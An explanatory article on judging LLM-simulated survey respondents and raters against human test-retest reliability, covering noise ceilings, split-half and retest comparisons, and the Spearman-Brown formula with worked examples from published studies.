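# Judging LLM-Simulated Human Answers Against Human Test-Retest Reliability

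## Simulated respondents and the noise in human answers

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers a question as a particular person, or kind of person, would. Researchers and companies use them for work they used to pay people to do, such as answering surveys and rating products. They evaluate a simulation by comparing its answers with those of real people.

Comparing simulated answers with human ones is difficult because people do not repeat their own answers perfectly. Someone who says on Monday that she would probably buy a new toothpaste may say two weeks later that she is not sure. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between the same people's answers on two occasions. If people match their own earlier answers only 80% of the time, a simulation that matches them 70% of the time is doing much better than it first appears. It should be judged against the highest agreement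 that noisy human data allow, which takes some care to estimate.

### How a persona prompt makes a respondent

A persona prompt turns a general-purpose model into a respondent by describing a person and instructing the model to answer the question that follows as that person. The shortest kind lists demographics. A researcher might describe a 43-year-old woman in Ohio who has trouble keeping to her monthly budget, add a page about a new toothpaste, and ask how likely she is to buy it. The model then produces an answer that its training makes likely for someone like her.

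Descriptions can be much longer. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared five kinds of description for the same people: demographics, a paragraph that each participant wrote about themselves, answers to other survey questions, the transcript of a two-hour interview (about 6,500 words on average), and the interview and survey answers together. A demographic prompt fits thousands of people equally well, so the simulated answer can at best be right about the group. With an interview in the prompt, it becomes reasonable to compare one participant's simulated answers with that person's real ones.

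Most surveys need many respondents, so a researcher simulating one writes a persona prompt for each member of the panel, runs the model on each prompt and pools the answers. According to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the name "silicon samples" for such panels. Market researchers tend to call the simulated respondents "synthetic consumers".

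### Who uses them

Much of the appeal of simulated respondents is that they cost far less than human ones. One survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article by the machine-learning researcher Ambuj Tewari on AM 920 The Answer. Fewer people respond than in the past, which raises the cost. The low price of simulated answers makes them suitable for work that comes before the real survey. Park and colleagues mention piloting a measure and estimating how people would react to a sudden event before any data on it exist.

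Companies have a similar use in mind. John Horton, an economist quoted in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, advises organisations to consider simulating the effects of decisions before making them. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that firms screen product ideas on simulated consumers and keep human panels for the most promising ones.

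Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation, has tried simulated respondents for its own learning but does not use them in its reporting. Its reasons are partly principle, since a poll exists to ask real people what they think, and partly how simulated respondents perform. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that they tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal.

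Developers of language models also need human judgments for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, paid annotators compare two responses and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on what such labels measure, point out that this procedure assumes that annotators have preferences and that the task captures them. A simulated rater is a simulated respondent that takes the annotator's place and judges the outputs of AI systems. A systematic error in a product test spoils one marketing decision, whereas the same kind of error in preference labels can affect the behaviour of the model trained on them.

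### The same question on two days

Purchase intent, a person's stated likelihood of buying a product, is the central measure in most tests of product ideas. In the surveys that Maier and colleagues analysed, people looked at a description of a product and then answered a question that often ended "how likely are you to purchase the product?" They chose a whole number from 1 to 5. On a typical scale, 1 means "definitely not" and 5 means "definitely yes". This is a five-point Likert scale, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who published the technique in 1932. Market researchers average the answers, although the numbers are only known to be in order and the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

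Suppose five people answer the same question about a toothpaste on a Monday and again two weeks later. Each person's "usual answer" is the one they would give most often if an interviewer could ask them many times and wipe their memory in between.

| Person | Usual answer | Monday | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Dev | 3 | 3 | 3 |
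| Ella | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Neither Ben nor Chloe has changed their mind about toothpaste. Ben had finished his old tube that Monday morning, so the new product looked unusually good to him. Chloe skimmed the description the second time and missed the mention of a flavour she dislikes.

A perfect model, one that outputs every person's usual answer, would match Monday's answers for four out of five people, or 80%. It would be wrong about Ben, who answered 5 on Monday instead of his usual answer, and no description of Ben could have prevented that error. A developer could raise Monday's score to 100% by tuning the model to output 5 for Ben, but the model would then be wrong about him on most other days.

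The five people match their own Monday answers in only three cases, or 60%, so the perfect model agrees with Monday's answers better than the people themselves do. This effect isn't limited to the invented numbers, because two sets of human answers both contain noise, while comparing a noise-free prediction with one set involves only that set's noise. A simulation can therefore, in principle, score above 100% of test-retest agreement without superhuman insight into toothpaste buyers, which makes that agreement a benchmark rather than a strict maximum.

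Averaging over many people reduces the noise but does not remove it. For example, two toothpastes might have true average ratings of 4.0 and 4.1, and a survey might show each to 200 different people. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about one point, chance alone shifts the difference between the two averages by about 0.1, as much as the true difference. The less popular toothpaste will then come out ahead in roughly one survey in six, and a model that always ranks the two correctly will look wrong in those surveys. Real product ideas can be this close together, as in the surveys of Maier and colleagues, where average purchase intent stayed close to 4.0.

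### Reliability, validity, ceiling and floor

Reliability is how free a measure is from random error. Classical test theory defines it as the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from real differences between the people or things being measured. Measurements of height come close to 1. Validity, a separate property, is whether the measure captures what its user wants to know.

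A measure can be reliable and still wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues give the case of an annotator who is asked which response is more "helpful" and takes the word to mean informative. She will make the same choices if asked again next month. If the developer wanted responses that give emotional support, her labels measure the wrong thing every time, and retesting will not reveal it. Surveys of purchase intent have a similar problem. A polite person who tells every interviewer that they would probably buy the product is consistent but may never buy anything. A simulation that reproduces that person's answers also reproduces the effect of their politeness, so a close match with a human survey is evidence about what people say in surveys, and other evidence is needed to show whether they would buy the product.

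The noise ceiling is the highest score that a perfect predictor could reach against noisy human data. In the toothpaste example it is 80%. For ratings, Cumlin (2026) defines it in *Rho-Perfect* as the correlation between a perfect predictor and the human ratings. Correlation measures how closely two sets of values rise and fall together, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Human ratings are noisy because raters differ in taste and in how they read the scale, and because the same rater varies with the time of day or the last meal.

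The ceiling depends on the dataset. Cumlin took two collections of speech recordings rated for quality from 1 to 5, randomly split each collection's raters into halves, and correlated the halves' average ratings. The correlation was 0.80 in one collection and 0.30 in the other. A model whose predictions correlated at 0.5 with one half's averages would be poor on the first collection but close to the limit on the second.

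A ceiling is hard to interpret without a floor, the score of a simple predictor that uses no language model. Park and colleagues twice asked their participants questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Always choosing the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and random guessing was right 35% of the time. A rule that treats everyone as the same person therefore reaches about 75% of human consistency (59.3/79.5). A simulation that reaches 76% of human consistency on those questions has shown almost no ability to tell one person from another. On questions with a lower floor, the same 76% might be impressive.

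### From Spearman to Converse

Francis Galton introduced the correlation coefficient in the 1880s, and Karl Pearson gave it its familiar form in 1896. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction for random error, which pulls a correlation towards zero and can make two closely related abilities look almost unrelated if the tests are unreliable enough. His method was to measure each thing more than once and use the agreement between the repeated measurements to estimate the correlation that error-free measurements would have shown. Researchers now use the same reasoning to calculate corrected correlations for simulated respondents.

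Spearman's correction assumes that a true value lies beneath the noise, which is not certain for opinions. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill asked survey respondents about the Metallic Metals Act, a law that did not exist, and offered four possible replies. About 70% of respondents chose an opinion.

Philip Converse, a political scientist, could go further than Gill because he had interviews with the same American voters from 1956, 1958 and 1960. In 1964 he reported that on a typical policy question only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, when ten would have done so by chance. In general, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If their opinions had been drifting, the 1958 answers should have predicted better, because less time had passed.

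The explanation that fit the answers was that some people hold a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random each time. The fit was nearly perfect for a question about government and private enterprise in housing and electric power, and looser for the others. Taken literally, thirteen in twenty means that six people have fixed opinions and fourteen answer at random, seven of whom give the same answer twice by chance. Even a perfect model could not expect to beat thirteen in twenty, because it could do no better than chance on the random answers.

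Converse considered whether the questions themselves were bad. He picked out people whose interviews showed an independent concern with an issue, and found that their answers to the same questions were much steadier. Reliability therefore depends on who is answering as well as on the question, and a survey item can have a high ceiling among people who care about the issue and a low one among everyone else.

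Later researchers found that unstable answers are not purely random. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this literature to preference labels, describe the political scientist John Zaller's view that people hold a mixture of considerations about a topic and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Wording alone can change the mixture. For example, people choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of a 10% mortality rate. On this view, an annotator who prefers response A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference that can be reasonable to train a model on. But an annotator with no preference may also choose A on a given day, and the two identical labels can only be told apart by repeating the question.

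In 2024, Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 Americans from interviews with them. The simulations matched the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*. In 2025, Maier and colleagues reported that simulated consumers reached 90% of human test-retest reliability across 57 product surveys, but they estimated that reliability by splitting each group of respondents in half, without asking anyone twice.

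## Choosing the human comparison: the same people again, a new sample or another rater

Park and colleagues reported 85% relative to a human retest, and Maier and colleagues reported 90% relative to a split human sample. The two procedures capture different kinds of noise, so the higher percentage does not show that Maier and colleagues simulated people better.

### What stays the same and what changes

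Every estimate of human noise comes from measuring something twice, and its meaning depends on what the researcher holds constant.

When the same people answer the same questions again, only the day changes. Agreement falls when someone answers differently the second time. Differences in taste between people don't lower it, because each person is compared only with themselves. This is the right test for a simulation of particular people, since it measures how well each person's first answers predict their second.

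Researchers can survey a new sample of different people and compare the averages or whole distributions of answers, to learn whether another survey of the same kind would have given the same result. A simulation of group averages should be judged by this comparison. Most researchers can't afford a second survey, so they often split one sample at random and treat the halves as two small surveys.

Asking another rater also means using a different person, but it compares single judgments instead of averages, so differences of taste count fully as disagreement. This comparison measures how well one person can stand in for another, which is the standard for a simulated rater that replaces one human rater.

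Suppose four people rate four toothpastes from 1 to 5, then rate them again two weeks later. Each cell gives the first rating, then the second.

| Person | Mint | Herbal | Charcoal | Cinnamon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5, 5 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Ben | 5, 5 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Chloe | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Dev | 5, 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 5 | 3, 3 |

- **Same people again:** Ana and Chloe repeat themselves exactly, a correlation of 1. Ben and Dev each exchange the ratings of two toothpastes, which gives 0.8. The average is 0.90.
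- **Another rater:** On Monday's answers, the six possible pairs of people correlate at 0.30 on average. For Chloe and Dev the correlation is negative, because Chloe's favourite is the one Dev likes least.
- **Split sample:** Four people form two pairs in three different ways. Correlating the pairs' average ratings on Monday gives 0.98, 0.27 and 0.36, an average of 0.54.

A simulation that scores 0.5 against Ana's answers is therefore a poor simulation of Ana. A simulated rater that correlates at 0.5 with individual people does better than another person would. If 0.5 is the correlation with the average ratings of a pair of people, the simulation does about as well as another pair would.

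Only the split-sample figure depends heavily on the size of the survey. If tastes varied this much and each half had 200 people, the two halves' averages would correlate at about 0.99, because individual tastes would largely average out. Adding people would not make Ana's answers more consistent or reduce the disagreement between Chloe and Dev.

Retesting the same people can overstate how closely a group's average ratings would match those of a new group, because the same people's tastes go into both averages. In the toothpaste data, the four people's average ratings on Monday and two weeks later correlate at 0.93, far above the 0.54 for separate pairs.

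The same thing happens in real surveys. In their two-week retest, Park and colleagues found that participants changed about a fifth of their answers, yet on average only 2% of the answers would have to change to turn the group's first distribution into its second. By the same measure, the public 2022 General Social Survey (GSS), which had different respondents, differed from the first distribution by 7.1%. Timing and recruitment probably account for part of that gap. Even so, a simulation that came within 7% would be about as close as another national survey, though not nearly as close as the retest.

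### Keeping the comparison independent and the same size

Splitting the raters in half imitates a new sample only if the halves share no raters. Cumlin tested a shortcut from speech research that compares the average ratings from half of the raters with the averages from all of them. The full set includes that half, so part of the agreement is built in. On the noisier of the two speech collections, the shortcut gave 0.72, while separate halves gave 0.30.

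The human comparison group should also be the same size as the simulated sample. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) splits each survey's respondents into two halves and uses one as the target. It scores the simulation and an equal-sized group of real people from the other half in the same way, and the real group's score shows how much error sampling alone would cause.

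The choice of human comparison can change the score a simulation should be expected to reach. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, an audit of simulated respondents, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) simulated 100 of 263 Lithuanian employees and scored the results from 0 to 1 on how well they reproduced the statistical patterns in the full survey. A held-out group of 53 real employees scored 0.83, while the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89. The smaller group gives noisier statistics, and the 100 also have the advantage of being among the 263 they are compared with. The fair target for a simulation of those 100 people is 0.89, because a perfect simulation would share that advantage.

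For raters, there is a further choice between one other person and the average of many. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, asked 304 Americans how likely someone would be to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person with phrases such as "a defined jawline". They calculated two human benchmarks:

- **A typical rater:** They correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, then averaged the results over all raters.
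- **The averaged ratings:** They estimated how much noise remained after averaging about 17 ratings per item, and from that the highest correlation a model could reach with the averages.

A model can match the group average better than the typical rater does and still fall well short of the limit for the average. Beating the typical rater is fairly easy because each rater has personal quirks that the average smooths out. The typical rater's agreement with the average is also higher than the agreement between two individual raters (0.43 against 0.30 in the toothpaste data), because averaging removes some of the noise on one side of the comparison.

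### How long to wait

People who remember their first answer can repeat it without reconsidering the question, so a short gap between tests inflates agreement. Over a long gap, people change their minds, which lowers agreement for reasons unrelated to measurement error. Waits of two to four weeks are a common compromise. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* uses retests two years apart for its GSS questions, so it treats the result as a lower bound on human reliability.

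A third session helps to separate error from lasting change, as it did in Converse's interviews. Under the usual assumptions, including that errors on different occasions are unrelated, the reliability of the middle session is

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between sessions one and two, and so on. If neighbouring sessions correlate at 0.60 and the outer two at 0.50, reliability is 0.36/0.50 = 0.72. A researcher with only two sessions would have reported 0.60.

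How much people's true answers change over a long gap depends on the question. Kiley and Vaisey, in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 attitude and behaviour questions from the GSS panels, which interviewed the same people in three waves. The pattern was complex, but it fitted settled dispositions better than active updating of beliefs. Much of the movement in attitudes therefore seems to be temporary. Facts about people's lives can be less stable than their attitudes. For example, someone who was employed in one wave and unemployed in the next may have answered correctly both times.

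Questions about a recent period have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling* (2012), a study of a method that recruits participants through their acquaintances, found low retest reliability for a question about the previous seven days. Accurate answers to such a question can change from one week to the next. But similar questions with no time limit were only slightly more reliable, which suggests that most of the inconsistency had another cause.

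Waiting between interviews does not undo the effect of the first one. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence that taking part in one wave changed later answers to at least some questions. Someone who had to form a view for the first interview may hold a firmer one by the second. Researchers can check for this by also giving the second questionnaire to new participants and comparing the two groups' average answers.

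### Running the second session

The second session should repeat the wording, response options and order of the first. If the order was random, each participant should get the same order as before. Otherwise the retest mixes the effect of a changed questionnaire with the effect of answering on a different day. Researchers can test separately whether rewording changes the answers and report that as a second figure. Interviewers can also affect agreement, and *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling* notes that meeting the same interviewer twice may have raised it.

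Attention checks are questions with an obvious correct answer, used to identify participants who are not reading. Careless answers lower human reliability, which makes the simulation look better. Wan and colleagues kept people who passed at least four of five checks. The researcher should set the rule for excluding people in advance, apply it to both sessions, and score the simulation on the same people used to measure human reliability. People who return for a second session may be more careful than those who drop out. If so, their reliability overstates that of the original sample.

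Small retests are of little use for expressing a simulation's score as a percentage of human reliability. *The Development and Validation of the Technology-Supported Reflection Inventory* (2021) retested 20 people after 14 days and found a reliability of 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.88. A simulation that scored 0.60 on that questionnaire would reach 68% of human reliability if the true figure were 0.88, and 143% if it were 0.42.

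If a question's true retest correlation is around 0.7, the standard formula gives these approximate 95% intervals:

| People retested | Interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 400 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) retested 80 people after at least a month and found correlations from 0.56 to 0.73 for its four-item scales. With 80 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.56 runs from about 0.39 to 0.69. The paper's very small p-values show only that the correlations are above zero.

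Pooling many questions gives a much tighter estimate. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) combined 49 questions answered twice by 2,058 people, typically about four weeks apart, and found a retest correlation of 0.612, with an interval from 0.602 to 0.623. Two details of the calculation are worth copying. It subtracts each question's average first, because differences in popularity between statements would otherwise inflate the correlation. It also calculates the interval by resampling people rather than individual answers, because each person's 49 answers are related.

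When the score is a correlation of item averages, each item is one data point, so a huge sample of people cannot make up for having only ten products. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

The human reliability figure must also use the same unit as the simulation's score, whether that is a single question or a scale. A scale that averages several questions is usually more reliable than any one of them. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023), which followed students over five waves, estimated by simulation that reliability would reach about 0.8 for a scale averaging 25 items. Dividing an LLM simulation's single-question score by the reliability of such a scale would make the LLM look worse than it is.

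### Errors that repeat

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. It recurs each time people are tested, so a retest cannot reveal it. An employee who agrees both that she likes change at work and that she dislikes it will probably do so again two weeks later, and her contradictory answers will raise test-retest reliability.

Suppose that 50% of the variation in answers comes from people's real attitudes, 20% from differences in their habit of agreeing and 30% from random error. Retest reliability includes both stable sources, so it is 0.70. The correlation between answers and real attitudes is √0.50, or 0.71. A better questionnaire that removed the effect of the habit would lower reliability to 0.50/0.80, or 0.63, but raise the correlation with real attitudes to 0.79.

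Splitting the sample does not reveal acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements, because both halves contain people who have it. Two raters can likewise agree because they share a bias. Detecting acquiescence requires questions worded in opposite directions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė average the raw answers to both kinds, which cancels out a person's actual attitude and leaves mostly the tendency to agree.

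### Published retest figures

*Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, by Michael Hout and Orestes Hastings (2016), gives the broadest set of reliability figures for American attitudes, based on three-wave panels from 2006 to 2014. Of 293 core questions, 62 had a reliability above 0.85 and another 71 were between 0.70 and 0.85. The other 160, more than half, were at or below about 0.70, although most questions scored well according to the abstract. Fifteen were below 0.40, mostly questions about discrimination and racial stereotypes. Facts about demography and religion were generally more reliable than opinions. Unemployment and hours worked were less reliable than most questions about work, probably because the recession of 2007–2009 caused real changes in both.

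*Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites the sociologist Duane Alwin's average reliabilities of 0.85 for factual questions and 0.66 to 0.68 for others, and a range of 0.68 to 0.74 for one life satisfaction question in four countries. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick examined 96 attitude measures and found that questions with more response options tended to be more reliable. A reliability near 0.65 is therefore ordinary for an opinion question, but reliability varies too much to use one number for every survey.

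That is a problem for the human figure of 0.78 in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit. They describe it as a pooled published figure and use it to judge how consistently models answer when run again. They do not name the studies behind it, the weight each received or the time between sessions, and they give no uncertainty interval. Their own data could not supply a replacement, because the 263 employees answered only once, in spring 2020. The value is plausible for scales that average several questions, but nobody can check whether it suits these scales. A model at 0.76 and one at 0.80 may therefore not fall on different sides of the human level.

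*Latent-Predisposition Personas* also takes its human reliability figures from a different sample, pairing respondents from 2024 with reliabilities from a 2006–08 panel, but it identifies the source, so readers can allow for the gap of about sixteen years. Figures from a different sample are good enough for planning a study, but to support a claim that a simulation has reached human reliability, it is safer to retest some of the people whose answers the simulation has to predict.

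| Intended use of the simulation | Human comparison | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how particular people would answer | The same people and questions, two to four weeks later | Retest enough people for a narrow interval |
| Estimate a population's average or spread of answers | A new sample, or two separate random halves | Match the size of the simulated sample |
| Rank products or messages by average rating | Correlation between two halves' averages across items | Use at least 50 items |
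| Replace one human rater | Agreement between one human rater and another | Use single judgments on both sides |
| Predict the average judgment of a panel | Reliability of the panel's average | Do not settle for beating a typical rater |
| Predict what people will do | Records of behaviour, such as purchases | A repeated survey cannot supply this evidence |

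## Calculating the ceiling and scoring a simulation against it

As the toothpaste example showed, a perfect predictor can match people's answers better than their own retest answers do. A simple model of what an answer contains shows how large this advantage can be.

### Why the ceiling is a square root

Take a survey that measures average purchase intent for many products, and treat each result as

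measured average = stable value + noise

The stable value is the average that endless repetitions of the survey would settle on. The noise differs each time. It averages out to zero and has no relation to the stable value or to the noise in other repetitions. Call the variance of the stable values across products S, and the variance of the noise N. (Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.)

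1. The stable values and the noise are unrelated, so the measured averages have variance S + N.
2. Two repetitions of the survey have only the stable values in common, so their covariance, the amount by which they vary together, is S.
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Here each standard deviation is √(S + N), so the two surveys correlate at r = S / (S + N). This r is also the survey's reliability.
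4. A perfect predictor outputs the stable values, which have variance S. Its covariance with one survey is also S, so its correlation with that survey is S / (√S × √(S + N)), which simplifies to √r.

If S is 0.64 and N is 0.36, two surveys correlate at 0.64 and the perfect predictor correlates with either of them at 0.80.

An imperfect simulation cannot predict the noise either. Its correlation with the survey is therefore its correlation with the stable values, multiplied by √r. Dividing by √r recovers the correlation with the stable values:

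corrected correlation = observed correlation / √r

The ceiling is the same square root even when the noise is larger for some products than for others. A blog post, *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026), derives this by showing that no predictor can beat one that outputs the expected measurement for each item.

### Three scores for one result

Suppose two human samples correlate at 0.64 and a simulation correlates at 0.56 with one of them. A researcher could report this result in three ways.

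The uncorrected 0.56 measures how well the simulation predicts this survey's results, including their noise. It is useful for forecasting the next survey of the same size, but it cannot be compared fairly with a score from a noisier or cleaner survey.

Dividing by r gives 0.56/0.64 = 0.875, so the simulation predicts the survey 87.5% as well as a second survey of another human sample would. The 90% reported for purchase intent is a ratio of the same kind, called correlation attainment.

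Dividing the observed correlation by √r gives the corrected correlation, 0.56/0.80 = 0.70. It estimates how closely the simulation follows the stable values, and a perfect simulation would score 1.

A perfect simulation would score 0.80/0.64 = 1.25 on that scale, so 0.875 does not mean that the simulation is 87.5% of the way to perfect. The maximum also depends on the reliability of the human data. The table shows one simulation across four surveys, with its correlation with the stable values held at 0.70.

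| Correlation between two human samples (r) | Simulation's observed correlation | Divided by r | Divided by √r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.875 | 0.70 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.70 |

A company could therefore raise its score from 78% to 100% by surveying fewer people. Dividing by r is still reasonable for a company deciding whether to replace a second survey of the same size with a simulation. But a score of 100% then means only that the simulation is as good as that survey, which may itself be poor.

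r is a ceiling on the share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation (0.80² = 0.64). Researchers most often mistake it for the ceiling on the correlation itself when they interpret split-half reliability, according to *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, a note based on a systematic review of the literature. This mistake makes models look closer to the limit than they are. Someone who scores a model by squared correlation should divide by r, not its square root. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) does this when predicting which problems a language model will get better at during training. For the invented simulation, the result is 0.56²/0.64 = 0.49, so the simulation explains about half of the explainable variance.

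The choice of divisor also matters in published results. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked 921 people how strongly properties such as harm apply to concepts such as a knife. Some people saw the concept alone, and others saw it in a sentence written to strengthen or weaken the association. The researchers then compared the average rating of four language models with the average rating of eight people.

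| Condition | Reliability of eight people's average | Models' correlation | Divided by √reliability | Divided by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept alone | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Weakening sentence | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Strengthening sentence | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Kolling and colleagues used the square root and reported 75–81%. Without it, the same data would have given 87–93%. A score of 1, which they describe as human-level agreement, is a stricter standard than that. A second panel of eight people would score only 0.92, 0.86 and 0.85 in the three conditions, because its own average contains noise.

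None of these scores would show that the models' ratings were too low, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change a correlation. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated the isolated concepts 3.23 on average, and the models rated them 2.18.

### Adjusting for the number of answers

A ceiling belongs to a particular amount of data. Averaging k times as many answers leaves the stable values alone and divides the variance of the noise by k, so reliability becomes S / (S + N/k). Written in terms of the original reliability r, this is

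new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published this formula in 1910. It assumes that the extra answers are as reliable as the existing ones and that their errors are unrelated to those in the existing answers. The ratings collected by Kolling and colleagues follow it closely. One person's rating of an isolated concept had a reliability of 0.40. For eight people, the formula gives 8 × 0.40 / (1 + 7 × 0.40) = 0.84, which matches the figure in the table.

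Researchers most often need the formula after splitting a sample. Suppose the two halves correlate at 0.64, but the researcher compares the simulation with the whole sample. With k = 2, the whole sample's reliability is 1.28/1.64 = 0.78, and the ceiling is 0.88. A simulation with a corrected correlation of 0.70 would then correlate with the whole sample at 0.62. Dividing 0.62 by the 0.64 correlation between the halves gives 97%, although comparing the same simulation with one half would give 87.5%. The difference comes entirely from using a larger sample in the numerator than in the denominator.

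For example, in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,271 residents of Baltimore and its surrounding county from their 2025 survey answers. Before the 2026 survey began, they registered predictions for 22 questions, including how far city and county residents would differ on each. The predicted differences correlated at 0.88 with the full 2026 results. Random halves of the 2026 respondents also correlated at 0.88 with each other, and a table in the paper labels this figure the ceiling, so the simulation appears to have reached it. But that ceiling applies to predicting half the sample, and the simulation correlated at 0.82 with one half. The formulas in the appendix give a ceiling of about 0.97 for the full sample, though they are approximate here because the paper uses rank correlations. The simulation did very well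 on this measure but left some room for improvement.

The Spearman-Brown formula can also estimate the reliability of a single rating from the reliability of an average. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model describe street images and a classifier estimate from the descriptions how safe each street would feel. They compared the estimates with 3,669 local ratings of 494 images, about 7.4 ratings per image. The correlation was 0.262 and the estimated ceiling was 0.737, so the corrected correlation is 0.262 / 0.737 = 0.36. A ceiling of 0.737 means that the average ratings have a reliability of 0.737² = 0.54. Setting k to 1/7.4 in the formula then gives a reliability of only 0.14 for a single rating.

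A researcher who knows the single-rating reliability r₁ can plan the next study by solving for the number of ratings that would give a target reliability R:

ratings per item = R × (1 − r₁) / (r₁ × (1 − R))

For the street images, a ceiling of 0.90 (R = 0.81) would take about 27 ratings per image. Parkinson and colleagues also tried a version of the system that performed 44% better on a standard benchmark, but its correlation with the local ratings was 0.250, no better than before. The ceiling was far above both results, so noisy ratings cannot be the main reason for the low scores, and more ratings would not have fixed them.

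### When the simulation is noisy too

Many simulations give somewhat different answers each time they run, which lowers the correlation further. If r(human) is the reliability of the human averages and r(model) is the correlation between two runs of the simulation, the correction for both kinds of noise is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r(human) × r(model))

With an observed correlation of 0.56, human reliability of 0.64 and a correlation of 0.81 between runs, correcting for noise in both the human answers and the simulation gives 0.56 / (0.80 × 0.90) = 0.78. Correcting for human noise alone gave 0.70. The higher figure estimates the result of averaging a very large number of runs. A company that plans to run the simulation once should use 0.70, because that run's randomness will affect its decision. Averaging five runs would be cheap and, by the Spearman-Brown formula,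 would raise the simulation's reliability from 0.81 to 0.96 and its expected correlation with the survey from 0.56 to 0.61.

The same formula shows how far a model can exceed a typical rater while remaining below the ceiling. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.25 and 17 people rate each item, each person's ratings will correlate at only about 0.46 with the average of the other 16, even when the raters differ only by random error. The ceiling for predicting the average of all 17 is 0.92, so a model that scores 0.60 beats the typical rater but reaches only 65% of the ceiling. Wan and colleagues add that a model can occasionally exceed either benchmark by luck, because the ratings are a finite sample.

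Correcting for noise in two measurements can also show that noise doesn't explain a low correlation between them. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much irrelevant text disturbed language models' answers to each question in several test sets, and whether it disturbed different models on the same questions. On one set, the measurements were reliable enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. The observed correlations were near zero, so the models were vulnerable on different questions.

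Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, applied the two-sided ceiling to image models that predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They trained each model ten times and used the agreement between the ten versions as its reliability. Several model types reached about 80% of the noise ceiling. But the VGG family did well mainly by predicting image quality, which tends to correlate with perceived authenticity. A simulation can come close to a ceiling by tracking something merely related to the answer, and it may fail on items where the two differ.

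### Percentage agreement

Accuracy on yes-or-no questions needs a different calculation. Suppose that a person gives their usual answer with probability p, which is at least one half, and that their answers on two occasions are independent. A perfect predictor always outputs the usual answer, so it is right with probability p. The person's two answers match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one:

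retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The retest agreement rate, p² + (1 − p)², can never exceed p. The unusual answer is no more likely than the usual one, so (1 − p)² is at most p × (1 − p), and p² + p × (1 − p) equals p. The perfect predictor therefore does at least as well as the retest. The two are equal only if p is 1, for someone who always gives the same answer, or one half, for someone who answers at random.

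For the other limit, suppose that everyone is equally consistent. If a is the retest agreement, solving a = p² + (1 − p)² for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

When people differ in consistency, the best possible accuracy is below this value. For example, if half of the people have p = 1 and half have p = 0.8, retest agreement is 0.84 and the best accuracy is 0.90, while the formula gives 0.91. Putting the two limits together:

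a ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

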